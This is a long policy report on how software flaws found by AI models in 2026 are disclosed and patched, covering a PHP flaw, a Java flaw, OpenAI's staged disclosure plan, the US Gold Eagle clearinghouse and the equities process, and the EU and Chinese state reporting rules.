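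The PHP project fixed the flaws in versions 8.2 and later. Owners of servers with older versions have to upgrade, and may need to change their website's code before it runs on the newer version. Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable PHP systems may not get a patch. That is far more than VirusTotal's 15 percent, but the two figures are compatible because some servers hide their version number and some owners of supported versions will never install the update.

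If Talos is roughly right, the six hours that Chainguard and the Foundation disagree about matter much less than the servers that will stay vulnerable for years. Early notice to vendors helps those servers only if somebody uses the time to make a patch for old versions or persuade the owners to upgrade.

### The five stages

OpenAI published its plan on the day of the PHP release. It said it had led a coalition of maintainers, researchers and security companies for two months, and it credited PHP's maintainers with leading the repair and release. It also said it had already found several other significant flaws and expected such findings to "increase sharply in the coming months".

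The plan is for flaws that affect many products at once, and Zorz describes its five stages:

| Stage | Who takes part | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maintainers, researchers and technical partners | Confirm the flaw, judge its effects, write and test a repair |
| 2 | Affected organisations that need a head start | Adapt the repair to older versions, test temporary protections, write filters |
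| 3 | Governments | Join the response |
| 4 | More distributors, service providers and operators | Prepare, once the repair and the disclosure plan are settled |
| 5 | Everyone, after the patch comes out | Install it, with guidance and continued help |

In the first stage, the people testing the repair also use the strongest AI models to look for ways around it and for related flaws. This would have caught the several other problems that the maintainer's agent found near the reported one in the cohttp case.

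OpenAI proposes three criteria for early notice: what part an organisation plays in protecting others, how much time it needs to prepare, and how well it can keep a secret. It would apply the same criteria to comparable organisations, and the maintainers would make the final decision. Each participant would get only the information its job requires. Some might get a description of what an attack looks like in a network's logs, and others might get a working demonstration.

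None of the three criteria concerns nationality or size, so the plan is more open on paper than Microsoft's partner programme. It is also clearer than Glasswing, which had no published criteria. How open it would be in practice depends on how the criteria are applied.

### A hosting firm and a small country's response team

Suppose a hosting firm runs two million PHP websites on its own servers, and a national response team of eight people serves a country of three million.

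The hosting firm can protect all its customers at once by installing a repair, and it can protect them sooner with a filter on its network. The response team usually has no access to the servers in its country. It protects people mainly by warning them, which it can't do during an embargo without spreading the secret, so on that view it has nothing to do until release day.

But release day went badly for many operators because they did not know whether they ran PHP or where to get the update. With a week's notice, a response team could have listed the country's visible PHP servers, marked those on unsupported versions and found a telephone number for each owner, all without disclosing the flaws. The team therefore qualifies for the second stage if protection includes getting other people ready, but not if it means control over the software. OpenAI's examples for that stage are a distributor,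 a hosting provider and a security vendor, all of which can act on software or traffic directly.

The time criterion should favour the response team. The hosting firm needs some days to test the repair, and can then use its own tools to install it on thousands of machines. Large companies can also hire people to patch faster. Hendrix and Faler note that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. The response team has eight people to reach ministries, hospitals and water companies, some of which have no computer staff. Upgrading from an unsupported version of PHP can take weeks.

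Yet OpenAI's plan brings in the hosting firm at the second stage and governments at the third, because nobody can install a repair that distributors haven't packaged. Upgrades to a supported version don't depend on the repair, though, and could begin much earlier. But a government that suddenly tells everyone to upgrade PHP gives attackers the same kind of hint that Chainguard had. A response team would need to hide the request in a general campaign against outdated software.

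On secrecy, the hosting firm can offer contracts, a security department and perhaps a record of past embargoes, but it also has many employees and a commercial interest in protecting its own customers first. The response team has few people who could leak, but its government may be able to demand what it knows, and it may never have taken part in an embargo. It can't build a record of keeping secrets if nobody shares any with it. Unless OpenAI or the maintainers accept other proof, such as membership of FIRST, the secrecy criterion will mostly admit organisations that have taken part in embargoes before.

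The PHP case gives no reason to presume that companies are better than governments at keeping a flaw secret. The mistaken video came from the firm that had reported the flaw, and the early release came from a vendor on the list. Nobody has publicly traced a leak to a government that was told, but only a few governments were told, and they had the secret for a shorter time.

A warning that PHP would need an urgent update on a certain date, with no details of the flaw, would need almost as much protection as a full one. OpenAI warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", and Chainguard found this flaw in one night from less information than such a warning would contain. Giving the response team shorter notice is therefore a better way to reduce the risk than giving it less detail. Three or four days' notice with enough detail to search for affected servers would also be more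 useful to the team than a month's notice of an unspecified flaw.

Finally, somebody has to propose the team to the maintainers, who make the final decision. People who write a programming language have no particular knowledge of the world's response teams and little time to learn about them during an emergency. In the PHP case, OpenAI and its partners contacted governments. A team that OpenAI doesn't know, in a country with no large technology company to propose it, could meet all three criteria without the maintainers ever considering it.

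The maintainers' authority also fits poorly with OpenAI's disclosure policy, which allowed the company to inform response teams and government bodies without the maintainer's consent. That older rule could help an excluded country, because one reluctant maintainer could not block a warning.

### When to speed up, and what OpenAI left open

Under the plan, the group would reconsider its timetable if attackers started using the flaw, information about it leaked, a public patch revealed it, or a stalled repair increased the risk to users. The leak of 20 October met the second condition, and PHP's maintainers brought the release forward. Adermann says the team had repeatedly reviewed the embargo as new information arrived.

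But OpenAI's conditions would not have settled the argument with Chainguard. They are grounds for reconsidering a timetable, which does not necessarily end an embargo, and Lorenc and Adermann disagree about whether failed attempts count as use by attackers. A workable rule would have to specify what evidence is enough, who judges it, and what a member may do when it disagrees. In 2024, when the PHP repair stalled for months, nobody would have started the five stages because nobody knew of a way to attack the flaw. Had they been started, the fourth condition might have helped.

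OpenAI asked maintainers, researchers and operators for help with several questions, including how long disclosure windows should be and how a project should weigh wide early notice against the risk of a leak. The PHP case gives some evidence on the second question, since close to 100 vendors kept quiet until the last days, although most of the public trouble came once the group that knew was at its largest. Zorz adds that the window may have to be short if publicly available models, which attackers can also use, are only slightly behind the ones that find the flaws.

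At least 758,000 PHP addresses depend on old versions that no longer get security updates, and those versions also need repairs. Distributors can sometimes adapt a repair for an older version, and the second stage gives them time to do so. Someone still has to pay for the work and get the owners to install the repair.

OpenAI also asked whether governments or operators should ever use a flaw to get into and patch systems that they own or are authorized to manage but can no longer log in to as administrators. For example, an agency that has lost the password to an old server could repair it this way. Beyond that, OpenAI imagines permanent scanning of the whole internet that either alerts the owners of vulnerable sites or patches the sites automatically.

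Alerts would be valuable to countries that are on no early-notice list, because the scanner would check a server in Malawi the same way as one in California. Automatic patching is much harder to accept, because a foreign company or government would be changing machines without the knowledge of the people who depend on them. If a patch broke a hospital's booking system, it isn't clear who would be responsible.

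### The Java flaw of November

The next case came four weeks later, on 17 November, when Oracle patched a critical flaw in Java that could let an attacker take over a server without a password. Government agencies and about 90 percent of Fortune 500 companies use the programming language, according to The New York Times. Otto (2026), in *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention*, reports that researchers at Calif had again used AI to find the flaw. Oracle gave it a severity score of 8.1 and credited two of the firm's researchers, Quang Luong and Albert Yang.

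News of this flaw also got out before Oracle's patch was available. The security firm watchTowr had named the flaw's CVE identifier and the versions affected, according to The Daily Tech Feed's *Oracle Rolling Out Critical Java Patch* (2026). Oracle had announced that it would repair 11 Java flaws that day but had not confirmed that this was one of them. The Hacker News' *Oracle to Patch 11 Java Flaws Today* (2026) also carried the unconfirmed report. No technical details were public at that point, so the leak resembled the first PHP rumour, but it had much less time to do harm.

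The end of the process matches OpenAI's fifth stage. *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA published guidance on the evening of the release, urging organisations to patch at once and to start with systems exposed to the internet. Advance notice would make it easier to write an alert within hours, but an agency could also write one from Oracle's announcement.

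It is unclear whether Oracle followed the earlier stages. It urged customers to install the patch and declined to comment further, according to TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026). Oracle had no duty to follow the stages, because OpenAI's plan is a proposal and leaves the final decision to the maintainer, here a large company with its own release schedule.

The second stage would have mattered most for Java. CISA told organisations to look for copies of Java inside other companies' applications, and many customers can't update these copies until the application's maker ships a new version. If those makers heard nothing before 17 November, their customers stayed exposed while the makers prepared and tested an update. A surprise release also leaves too little time for testing. According to Hendrix and Faler, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the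 Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency in the week around the Java patch, and The Wall Street Journal linked them to hurried patching. Nobody has shown that the Java update caused any of the outages, and some may have begun before it came out.

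## Gold Eagle: the United States clearinghouse for flaws

American agencies joined the PHP response after private researchers had found the flaws and maintainers had begun repairing them. Since July 2026 the United States has also run a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, which collects reports of flaws found by AI and passes them to people who can fix them. The government also keeps some flaws secret for its intelligence agencies and armed forces to use. Anyone who reports a flaw to Gold Eagle, or hopes to learn of one from it, has reason to ask how the government separates the two activities.

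### The order and the agencies in charge

President Trump ordered the clearinghouse on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Treasury had 30 days to form it, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The clearinghouse has to find and confirm flaws, decide which repairs are most urgent, help distribute patches, and coordinate searches so that participants don't all scan the same code. Companies take part voluntarily, and the order provided no new money.

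The White House announced Gold Eagle's launch on 14 July, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The Treasury manages the clearinghouse, CISA helps to run it, and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) also takes part. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, presented the project to reporters, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The Super Intelligence Force, which took part in the PHP response, did not yet exist at the launch, so it has no role in Gold Eagle's founding documents.

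### What happens to a report

Anyone can report a flaw to Gold Eagle, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. Reports arrive through VINCE, an online platform at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which also houses the coordinator CERT/CC. Gold Eagle's software checks the reports and removes duplicates. A report that meets CISA's requirements then opens a case in VINCE, and coordinated disclosure proceeds under the existing rules (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*).

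The government also intends to search for flaws itself. A senior official told reporters that it would use closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Confirmed findings should go to software vendors, system operators, federal agencies and critical infrastructure, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) by the law firm Wiley Rein.

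Officials have described Gold Eagle in two different ways. In its launch statement, the White House (2026) called it "a new operational model for cyber defense". A month later, CISA called it "a software capability" for taking in, checking and de-duplicating reports. Both can be true, but CISA's description covers only the first part of what Trump ordered and leaves out the harder work of getting flaws repaired and patches installed.

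Gold Eagle was still operating in the autumn. In September CISA was moving its reports to VINCE-NT, a more automated platform (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*). On 9 October Federal News Network's *Cyber Leaders Exchange 2026* (2026) featured Chris Butera, a cybersecurity leader at CISA, on how the programme was coordinating the search for bugs. The administration did not name the participating companies at launch, though Anthropic had said it would join.

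Foreign governments and companies have no clear place in Gold Eagle. The order doesn't exclude them, and it sets no nationality requirement for participating companies. But Trump described the wider policy as an "America First cybersecurity effort", and the White House statement refers only to American infrastructure companies and the nation's own systems. A researcher in Kenya can send in a report, and a German company should hear about a flaw in its own product, because nobody else can fix it. But neither document includes any commitment to a Kenyan response team, or to a German hospital that only uses the product.

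### Too few analysts, too many clearinghouses

A month after the launch, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling flaws, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC did not have enough funding for analysts to run a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for the 2027 fiscal year. Moussouris's worry seems justified, because Anthropic has far more money for this work and still has thousands of findings waiting.

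Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, thought concern about checking the reports was "probably a bit outdated", since companies had become much better at telling real flaws from nonsense. The low error rate of Anthropic's OSS Scanner supports his view. But Gold Eagle takes reports from anyone, so most of those it receives may be invalid, the problem that made Google restrict its open-source bounty programme.

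Several private clearinghouses were already operating. The Linux Foundation had created Akrites with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, Chainguard had launched Athena with partners including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, and IBM and Red Hat had started Lightwell. Alex Stamos, security chief at Corridor, saw "no need for the government to step in". Lorenc hoped the programmes could work together, with "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". Both work for companies that sell security products, and Lorenc's company runs one of the competing programmes. Still, a volunteer maintainer could now hear about the same flaw from four clearinghouses as well as its finder.

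Gold Eagle can't prevent this, because it can only coordinate people who join. Researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever software they choose and writing directly to maintainers. Moussouris thought a more realistic goal was to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's searches.

### Trust and legal protection

The experts also doubted that people would trust the Treasury with details of unrepaired flaws. Researchers and maintainers have worked with CERT/CC for decades and know CISA, but they have no such history with the Treasury, which was chosen partly because large banks were among the first users of Mythos. Stamos wanted the government to rebuild CISA, which had lost staff and partnerships under Trump, instead of creating something new.

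A database of unrepaired flaws would also be valuable to attackers. In Luta Security's July essay *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris asks why anyone would break into a thousand organisations when one break-in could yield flaws from all of them. Gold Eagle can limit the damage from a break-in by deleting details once a maintainer has them and by giving each analyst access only to assigned cases. But it can't remove the risk while reports pile up, so the shortage of analysts also makes the database a better target.

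Companies also have legal worries, because a firm that reports an unrepaired flaw in its own product gives the government evidence that it knew about the problem. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that there was little detail about what protection such a firm would get. A 2015 law shields companies that share threat information, but Congress had extended it only to 30 September 2026. Wiley Rein's lawyers suggested using contract terms instead if the law lapsed.

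### Where a government can help

Even sceptics thought Gold Eagle could help people decide what to patch first. The government knows which industries foreign spies and criminals are attacking, which a maintainer with forty open reports usually doesn't know. The government can also tell the operator of an old industrial machine how to reduce the danger when no patch exists. Lorenc said that telling people about a flaw and what to do about it is "a really important role for the government".

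Moussouris is more cautious here, because the right order depends on the organisation. A hospital, a bank and a federal agency might all run the same flawed program, but only the hospital has patients connected to it. Gold Eagle can tell all three that attackers are using the flaw, but each has to work out what it can safely switch off.

Small utilities and local governments could gain more than most because they often have nobody to study new flaws. Bob Costello, formerly CISA's chief information officer, thought shared information could "level the playing field" for them. Owners of unsupported software could also gain more than most. Users sometimes write their own patches for versions that the maintainers have abandoned, and a clearinghouse could tell others about these patches. This could help owners of the old PHP servers that the October release left without a fix.

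The White House promised coordination "at a speed and scale never seen before". Moussouris advised officials not to "boil the ocean" and to measure repair times now, because otherwise nobody could tell later whether Gold Eagle had helped.

### How the United States decides to keep a flaw secret

American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it for their own use. "Equities" means the interests each agency has in the decision. The White House published the current charter for the process in November 2017.

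It applies to flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. An agency that has one notifies a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. The secretariat tells the other agencies, and those with an interest have five working days to agree or object. If they can't agree, the matter goes to a board that normally meets once a month and can decide by majority vote. The government tries to inform the vendor within seven working days of a decision to disclose, and the agencies review a decision to keep a flaw secret after a year.

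Ten departments and agencies have seats on the board: the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce departments, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the White House budget office. The charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding intelligence, law enforcement or national security reason against it. It groups the questions for the board under four headings:

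| Interest | What the board considers |
|---|---|
| Defence | How widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to learn of the flaw, what harm they could do, and whether enough users would install a patch |
| Intelligence, law enforcement and military operations | What agencies could gain from the flaw, and whether they have another way to get it |
| Commercial | How companies would react if they learned that the government had known |
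| International | How the same news would affect relations with other countries |

The board can also choose something in between, such as telling certain organisations how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, or informing allied governments in secret.

Some flaws never reach the board. If the United States learned of a flaw from a foreign government or a company under a nondisclosure agreement, the agreement can prevent disclosure. Andrew Crocker, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Dark Reading in 2017 that this was a problem because such agreements were reportedly very common. The charter also exempts flaws that come from security researchers or are found while responding to attacks, if the government intends to disclose them quickly.

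### What secrecy is worth when everyone can search

In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, and Michael Daniel, President Obama's former cyber coordinator, argue that the coming surge of AI-found flaws requires changes to this process. Rapid7, a security company, has also called for updating it.

The number of flaws is the simplest reason. The government told Congress that it disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023. If the government's own searches found one percent as many flaws as Project Glasswing's members reported between April and July 2026, agencies would have more than 300 a month to consider, with five working days for each. That would be too many for agencies to give each flaw the attention the charter assumes.

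Rediscovery, in which somebody else finds the same flaw, is a deeper problem. The charter already tells the board to consider how likely attackers are to learn of a flaw, but the old estimates of that likelihood may be wrong. In the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7 percent of a stockpile of secret flaws within a year, or about six in every 100. At that rate, an agency could expect a secret flaw to stay useful for a long time, and keeping it secret exposed the public to a fairly small risk that somebody else would find it.

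In Echo's test of three AI models, by contrast, another model had found the same flaw in 30 percent of cases. If an agency held 100 secret flaws, and three separate searches each had a 30 percent chance of finding any given one, only about 34 would still be secret. This estimate exaggerates the risk, because a flaw that one model misses is probably harder for the next one to find too. Echo also searched open-source code, and spies may prefer flaws in closed products that fewer people can examine. Even so, a yearly review looks much too slow when a rival can repeat a search in an afternoon.

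Using a flaw can also reveal it to others faster than before. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, repeated the cohttp maintainer's warning that a rumour of a flaw is enough for an AI agent to find it. An attack often leaves more evidence than a rumour, such as records showing which program the intruder came through. The victim's security team, or another country's spies, can give those records to an agent and ask it to find the flaw.

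An intelligence agency could draw the opposite conclusion and keep more flaws, using each one quickly before it loses its value. This makes sense for the agency, but it would be worse for the public than the old practice, because a high chance of rediscovery means foreign attackers are also likely to have the flaw. In an abstract that Schneier reprinted, Melissa Hathaway notes that AI flaw-finding is emerging in both the United States and China. If both countries keep the same flaw secret, each can use it against the other, and hospitals in both stay exposed.

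The agency loses less by disclosing a flaw than it might seem. If its models find flaws easily, it can replace the one it gives up. It can also keep using the disclosed flaw against targets who never install the patch, as many owners of old PHP servers won't. The case for secrecy is strongest when few people use the product, an important target depends on it, and rivals don't have the method that found the flaw. The process should still allow the agency to keep such a flaw secret for a few months.

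For the rest, the better default would be to disclose each flaw unless an agency objects within days and explains why others are unlikely to find it. Any decision to keep a flaw secret should expire after weeks or months, not a year. This would also solve much of the workload problem, since people would have to discuss only the flaws an agency wanted to keep secret.

### The same agencies on both sides

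The NSA gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign computers. It also runs the secretariat of the equities process, and the Treasury had to consult it when forming Gold Eagle. The three departments that implement Gold Eagle (Treasury, Homeland Security and War) all sit on the equities board. A foreign government cannot tell whether a flaw reported to one programme is shared with the other.

Neither Trump's order nor the White House's launch statement mentions the equities process. The exemption for researchers' reports should cover most submissions through VINCE, but only if the government intends to disclose the flaws quickly. It doesn't clearly cover flaws that the government itself finds using Mythos. The order also provides for nondisclosure terms when AI companies give the government early access to models. If those terms covered the flaws a model finds, they could keep those flaws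 from the board.

Keeping a flaw secret has also harmed people abroad before. The NSA kept a serious Windows flaw secret for years, until unknown people stole and published its tool for exploiting it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry attack used the flaw to spread to about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across Britain. Those hospitals had no part in the decision to keep the flaw secret. Under the charter, the board is to consider American government systems, businesses and consumers when it judges whether enough people would install a patch. It considers foreign countries mainly as a matter of diplomatic relations.

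There are some safeguards. Reporting to Gold Eagle is voluntary, whereas Chinese law compels companies to report flaws to the state. CERT/CC normally publishes flaws after 45 days even if there is no fix, which keeps them from staying secret for years. In 2018 Art Manion of CERT/CC said he knew of no leak by the American government's response teams. But 45 days is long enough to break into a ministry, and Manion's statement about leaks doesn't rule out an agency quietly using a flaw itself.

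When CISA required federal agencies to accept flaw reports from outside researchers, it promised not to send the bugs it collected to the equities process, according to Bradbury in *CISA launches security bug reporting program*. That promise covered only reports made under one directive. The government could extend it to every flaw that Gold Eagle receives or finds. Under the extended promise, Gold Eagle would have to tell the maintainer within a fixed number of days, and no agency could use the flaw for an attack in the meantime.

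The rule would also have to cover flaws that an intelligence agency says it found independently. Otherwise, the agency could claim independent discovery whenever a flaw on its own list also appeared on Gold Eagle's. If a flaw is on Gold Eagle's list, the software's maintainer will soon repair it anyway, so the agency would give up only a few weeks of use. Intelligence officials might object that having to check their secret flaws against Gold Eagle's list would reveal those flaws to more people. A small group with access to both lists could do the checking.

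Foreign governments would want evidence that officials were following the rule, and Anthropic's ledger is a partial model for providing it. Gold Eagle could publish a hash of each finding on the day it arrived, then reveal the details and the date the maintainer was told once a patch was out. Anyone could then see how long the government had held the flaw. The ledger would not show whether anyone had exploited the flaw during that time. To check, foreign governments would have to trust American auditors, or Gold Eagle would have to let an outside body inspect its access records.

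### Who controls the models and the test results

A country that doesn't trust Gold Eagle could use a strong model to look for flaws itself, but the US government also influences access to such models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure group disclose.io, described a "federal access wall" around the best American models in late June. It also reported that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, to stop publishing its evaluations.

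The claim about access correctly describes what happened but is partly wrong about why. Trump's order sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence. *Policy Pulse* treated the return of Mythos 5 to selected American organisations as the first clearance under this scheme. But agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme, and Anthropic had withdrawn the model in June because the government ordered it to. The Congressional Research Service likewise treats that suspension as a separate approach.

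OpenAI's case was closer to the voluntary approach. According to *Policy Pulse*, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol. So the government controlled early access to both models, by request in OpenAI's case and by command in the other, and the result for foreign applicants was much the same.

Smaller American organisations may fare better. Trump ordered CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including the strongest AI models where appropriate. The order makes no similar provision for such organisations abroad.

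The newsletter's claim that CAISI was told to stop publishing evaluations has less support. The order creates a classified process for testing what models can do in cyberattacks and lets officials share results with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it doesn't tell CAISI to stop publishing. The Congressional Research Service mentions no such instruction in its July account of the order, and adds that the government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. Officials may have given CAISI the instruction privately, but the newsletter cites only other outlets for it.

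Classified testing still leaves outsiders with less information, whether or not anyone gave that instruction. A response team in a small country needs to know what the newest models can do so it can judge how quickly attackers could turn a patch into an attack. Britain's AI Security Institute still publishes such results. In May it found that models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own was doubling every 4.7 months.

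## Laws and guidance on telling the state: the European Union, China and four allied countries

Companies can choose whether to take part in Gold Eagle, but the European Union and China require them to report certain flaws to the state, sometimes before a repair exists. The EU requires a report only when attackers are already using a flaw, while China requires one for any flaw that a company learns of in its own products. Agencies in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain have published joint, non-binding advice on handling flaw reports.

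### What manufacturers must report in the EU

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, passed in 2024, sets security rules for most hardware and software sold in the Union, though medical devices and cars come under other laws. Most of the Act applies from December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must also report severe security incidents, such as a break-in that could let someone insert malicious code into a product's updates.

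According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a flaw counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's test attack doesn't meet that definition, and a failed attempt probably doesn't either. So the probing that Chainguard and the PHP Foundation argued about in October probably wouldn't have required a report.

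The text of the Act on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets three deadlines for an exploited flaw. An August list from ENISA gives the details due at each stage:

| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer learns of the exploitation | Product, a title, and the EU countries where it is available, if known |
| Notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer learns of it | General nature of the flaw and the attack, and what users can do |
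| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other protection is available | Full description, severity, details of the fix, and the attacker if known |

For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the second one.

The early warning does not have to include technical details, but it names a product that has a serious flaw. Chainguard found the PHP flaw in one night from about that much information, so even this first report needs careful protection. The reporting rules also set no deadline for fixing the flaw. If a manufacturer never produces a fix or any other protective measure, its final report is never due, although the response team can ask for progress reports.

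Manufacturers must also tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves. If a manufacturer is too slow, the response team may warn users directly. Reporting a flaw does not by itself increase a company's legal liability, which addresses part of American companies' worry about Gold Eagle.

The duty also covers products that companies sold before the law applied and products they no longer support, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. The maker of a discontinued router must therefore tell the authorities when it learns that attackers are using a flaw in it, even if it no longer has to repair the router. The authorities could then warn the owners. Companies don't have to search their old products for such flaws.

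The reporting duty applies from 11 December 2027 to organisations that support open-source software, which the Act calls stewards. The PHP Foundation would probably count as a steward.

### Who sees a European report, and who may have to wait

A manufacturer files one report on an online platform run by ENISA. The report goes to ENISA and to the national response team of the country where the manufacturer makes most of its decisions about product security. A company with no main office in the EU reports in the country of its authorised representative. If it has no representative, it reports in the country of its importer or, failing that, its distributor. If it has none of these, it reports in the country where most of its users are.

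The first team must pass the report without delay to the teams of every other EU country where the manufacturer says the product is available. Malta's team should therefore get the same report as Germany's if the product is on sale in Malta, without applying to anyone or being a large customer. The authorities that enforce product rules get the parts of the report they need. The Act's reporting articles do not give response teams outside the Union a right to these reports.

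The first team can delay passing a report on, under conditions that the Commission added in December 2025 and that took effect in May 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) allows a delay only if sharing would do more harm than good and limits on how recipients handle the report would not solve the problem. One of four further conditions must also hold:

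- The manufacturer expects to have a fix or other protection within 72 hours.
- The report contains enough detail for someone to build an attack from it.
- The team can share part of the report, and that part is enough for other teams to protect their countries.
- The team learned of the flaw while acting as coordinator in a disclosure that is still under way.

If the promised fix doesn't arrive within 72 hours, a team relying on the first condition has to share the report.

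A team can also withhold a report from a particular country's team if it has good reason to doubt that the other team can keep it secret. The European Commission gives as examples a recent break-in, outdated software and a serious shortage of resources. A small, poorly funded team could therefore lose early notice inside the EU too. But the reason has to concern that team's security, and unlike Chinese firms in Microsoft's programme, the team can regain access by showing that it has fixed the problem.

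ENISA normally receives the full report immediately. In rare cases, a manufacturer can give it only a general outline, for example when attackers have used the flaw in only one country or when wider sharing would create an imminent high risk. ENISA can recommend sharing the full report if it sees a danger to the whole EU market, but the team that first received the report decides.

In October 2023, while the EU was negotiating the law, more than fifty security experts warned in an open letter that governments could use reports of unrepaired flaws for spying, and that a store of such reports would attract attackers. They asked for an explicit ban on using the reports for intelligence or attacks. The reporting articles contain no such ban, although they limit sharing to those who need to know when a flaw has no fix. The experts' concern applies to the EU as it does to Gold Eagle, because several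 member states also run intelligence services that break into computers.

### The platform's first months

ENISA opened the platform on the day the duty began. Manufacturers have to type each report into a web form because the platform can't yet accept reports directly from their own systems (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The platform works only in English. To avoid delays, ENISA lets a company's representative file up to 20 reports before the national team confirms that the person works for that company.

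The reporting platform has had small faults. Its timer for the second report counts 48 hours from the early warning instead of 72 hours from when the manufacturer learned of the attack. If a company sends its warning quickly, the platform can mark the second report overdue before the legal deadline. ENISA plans to correct this. It upgraded the platform on 20 October, mainly changing how a company adds staff to its account, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

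The larger gap is that the platform doesn't yet accept reports of flaws that attackers aren't exploiting. The Act lets anyone report such a flaw voluntarily to a national team or ENISA, so an AI company could warn European authorities about a serious finding, but for now it has to contact a national team directly.

ENISA didn't say in its October update how many reports it had received, so outsiders can't tell whether manufacturers are complying or how often teams delay sharing. Its first report on trends isn't due until September 2028. The number of flaws to report should be manageable, though. At the rate VulnCheck has recorded, attackers would be using roughly 1,400 of this year's 100,000 or so flaws, and some of those are in products the duty doesn't cover.

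Once a fix or other protection is available, ENISA adds the flaw to the European vulnerability database if the flaw is publicly known and the manufacturer agrees. ENISA opened this public catalogue in 2025, with its own numbers alongside the CVE identifiers. It gives the world a second catalogue if the American-funded CVE programme is disrupted. Response teams in any country can read it, but it doesn't give them early notice of flaws, because attackers can read it too.

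### China's two-day rule

China's industry ministry, internet regulator and police ministry jointly issued the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, which took effect on 1 September 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in a product it provides must report it to the industry ministry's platform within two days, naming the product and version and describing the flaw's technical features and likely harm. The ministry passes the report to a police notification centre and to CNCERT/CC, the national response team.

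The company must report a flaw however it was found, whether or not attackers know about it and whether or not a fix is ready. If a Chinese manufacturer uses an AI model to find 500 flaws in its own products, it has to send the ministry 500 reports, most of them long before it can repair the flaws. As AI gets better at finding flaws, the Chinese state will know about more unrepaired ones. The number of reports in the EU will grow much more slowly unless attackers also start using a larger share of flaws.

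Finders in China also may not publish a flaw before the manufacturer has a fix, unless the authorities agree, and they may not give unpublished details to any organisation or person abroad except the product's provider. A researcher in Shanghai can therefore report an unpublished flaw in Windows to Microsoft, but can't send it to CERT/CC in Pittsburgh or ask ENISA to warn European hospitals about it.

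The two-day duty covers only a company's own products, and the rules merely encourage other finders to report. In practice, the ministry seems to expect more. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a critical flaw in Log4j, a logging library used around the world, and followed the usual international practice of first telling the maintainer, in this case the Apache project. Reuters reported that December that the ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

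### Do the reports reach Chinese intelligence?

China's regulations encourage finders to report flaws to a number of places, including a database run by the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. Western researchers have long identified this centre as part of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In 2017 the security firm Recorded Future found that the database tended to publish serious flaws late when hackers linked to the Chinese state were using them.

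*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, traced where China's compulsory flaw reports go. It found that CNCERT/CC shares flaw reports with a group of technical partners that included the Ministry of State Security's Beijing office, and a university and a security company with past links to military hacking.

In its 2022 *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft drew a similar conclusion from attacks. It said that hackers based in China were using more previously unknown flaws, and that this probably reflected the first full year of the country's reporting rules.

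The study shows that intelligence officers can probably see many of the reports, but not what they do with them. Microsoft's evidence is weaker, because Chinese hackers might have found more flaws through better training or larger budgets. No public case traces a particular flaw from a company's mandatory report to a state attack. Such proof would be very hard to get, since only the Chinese authorities have the records.

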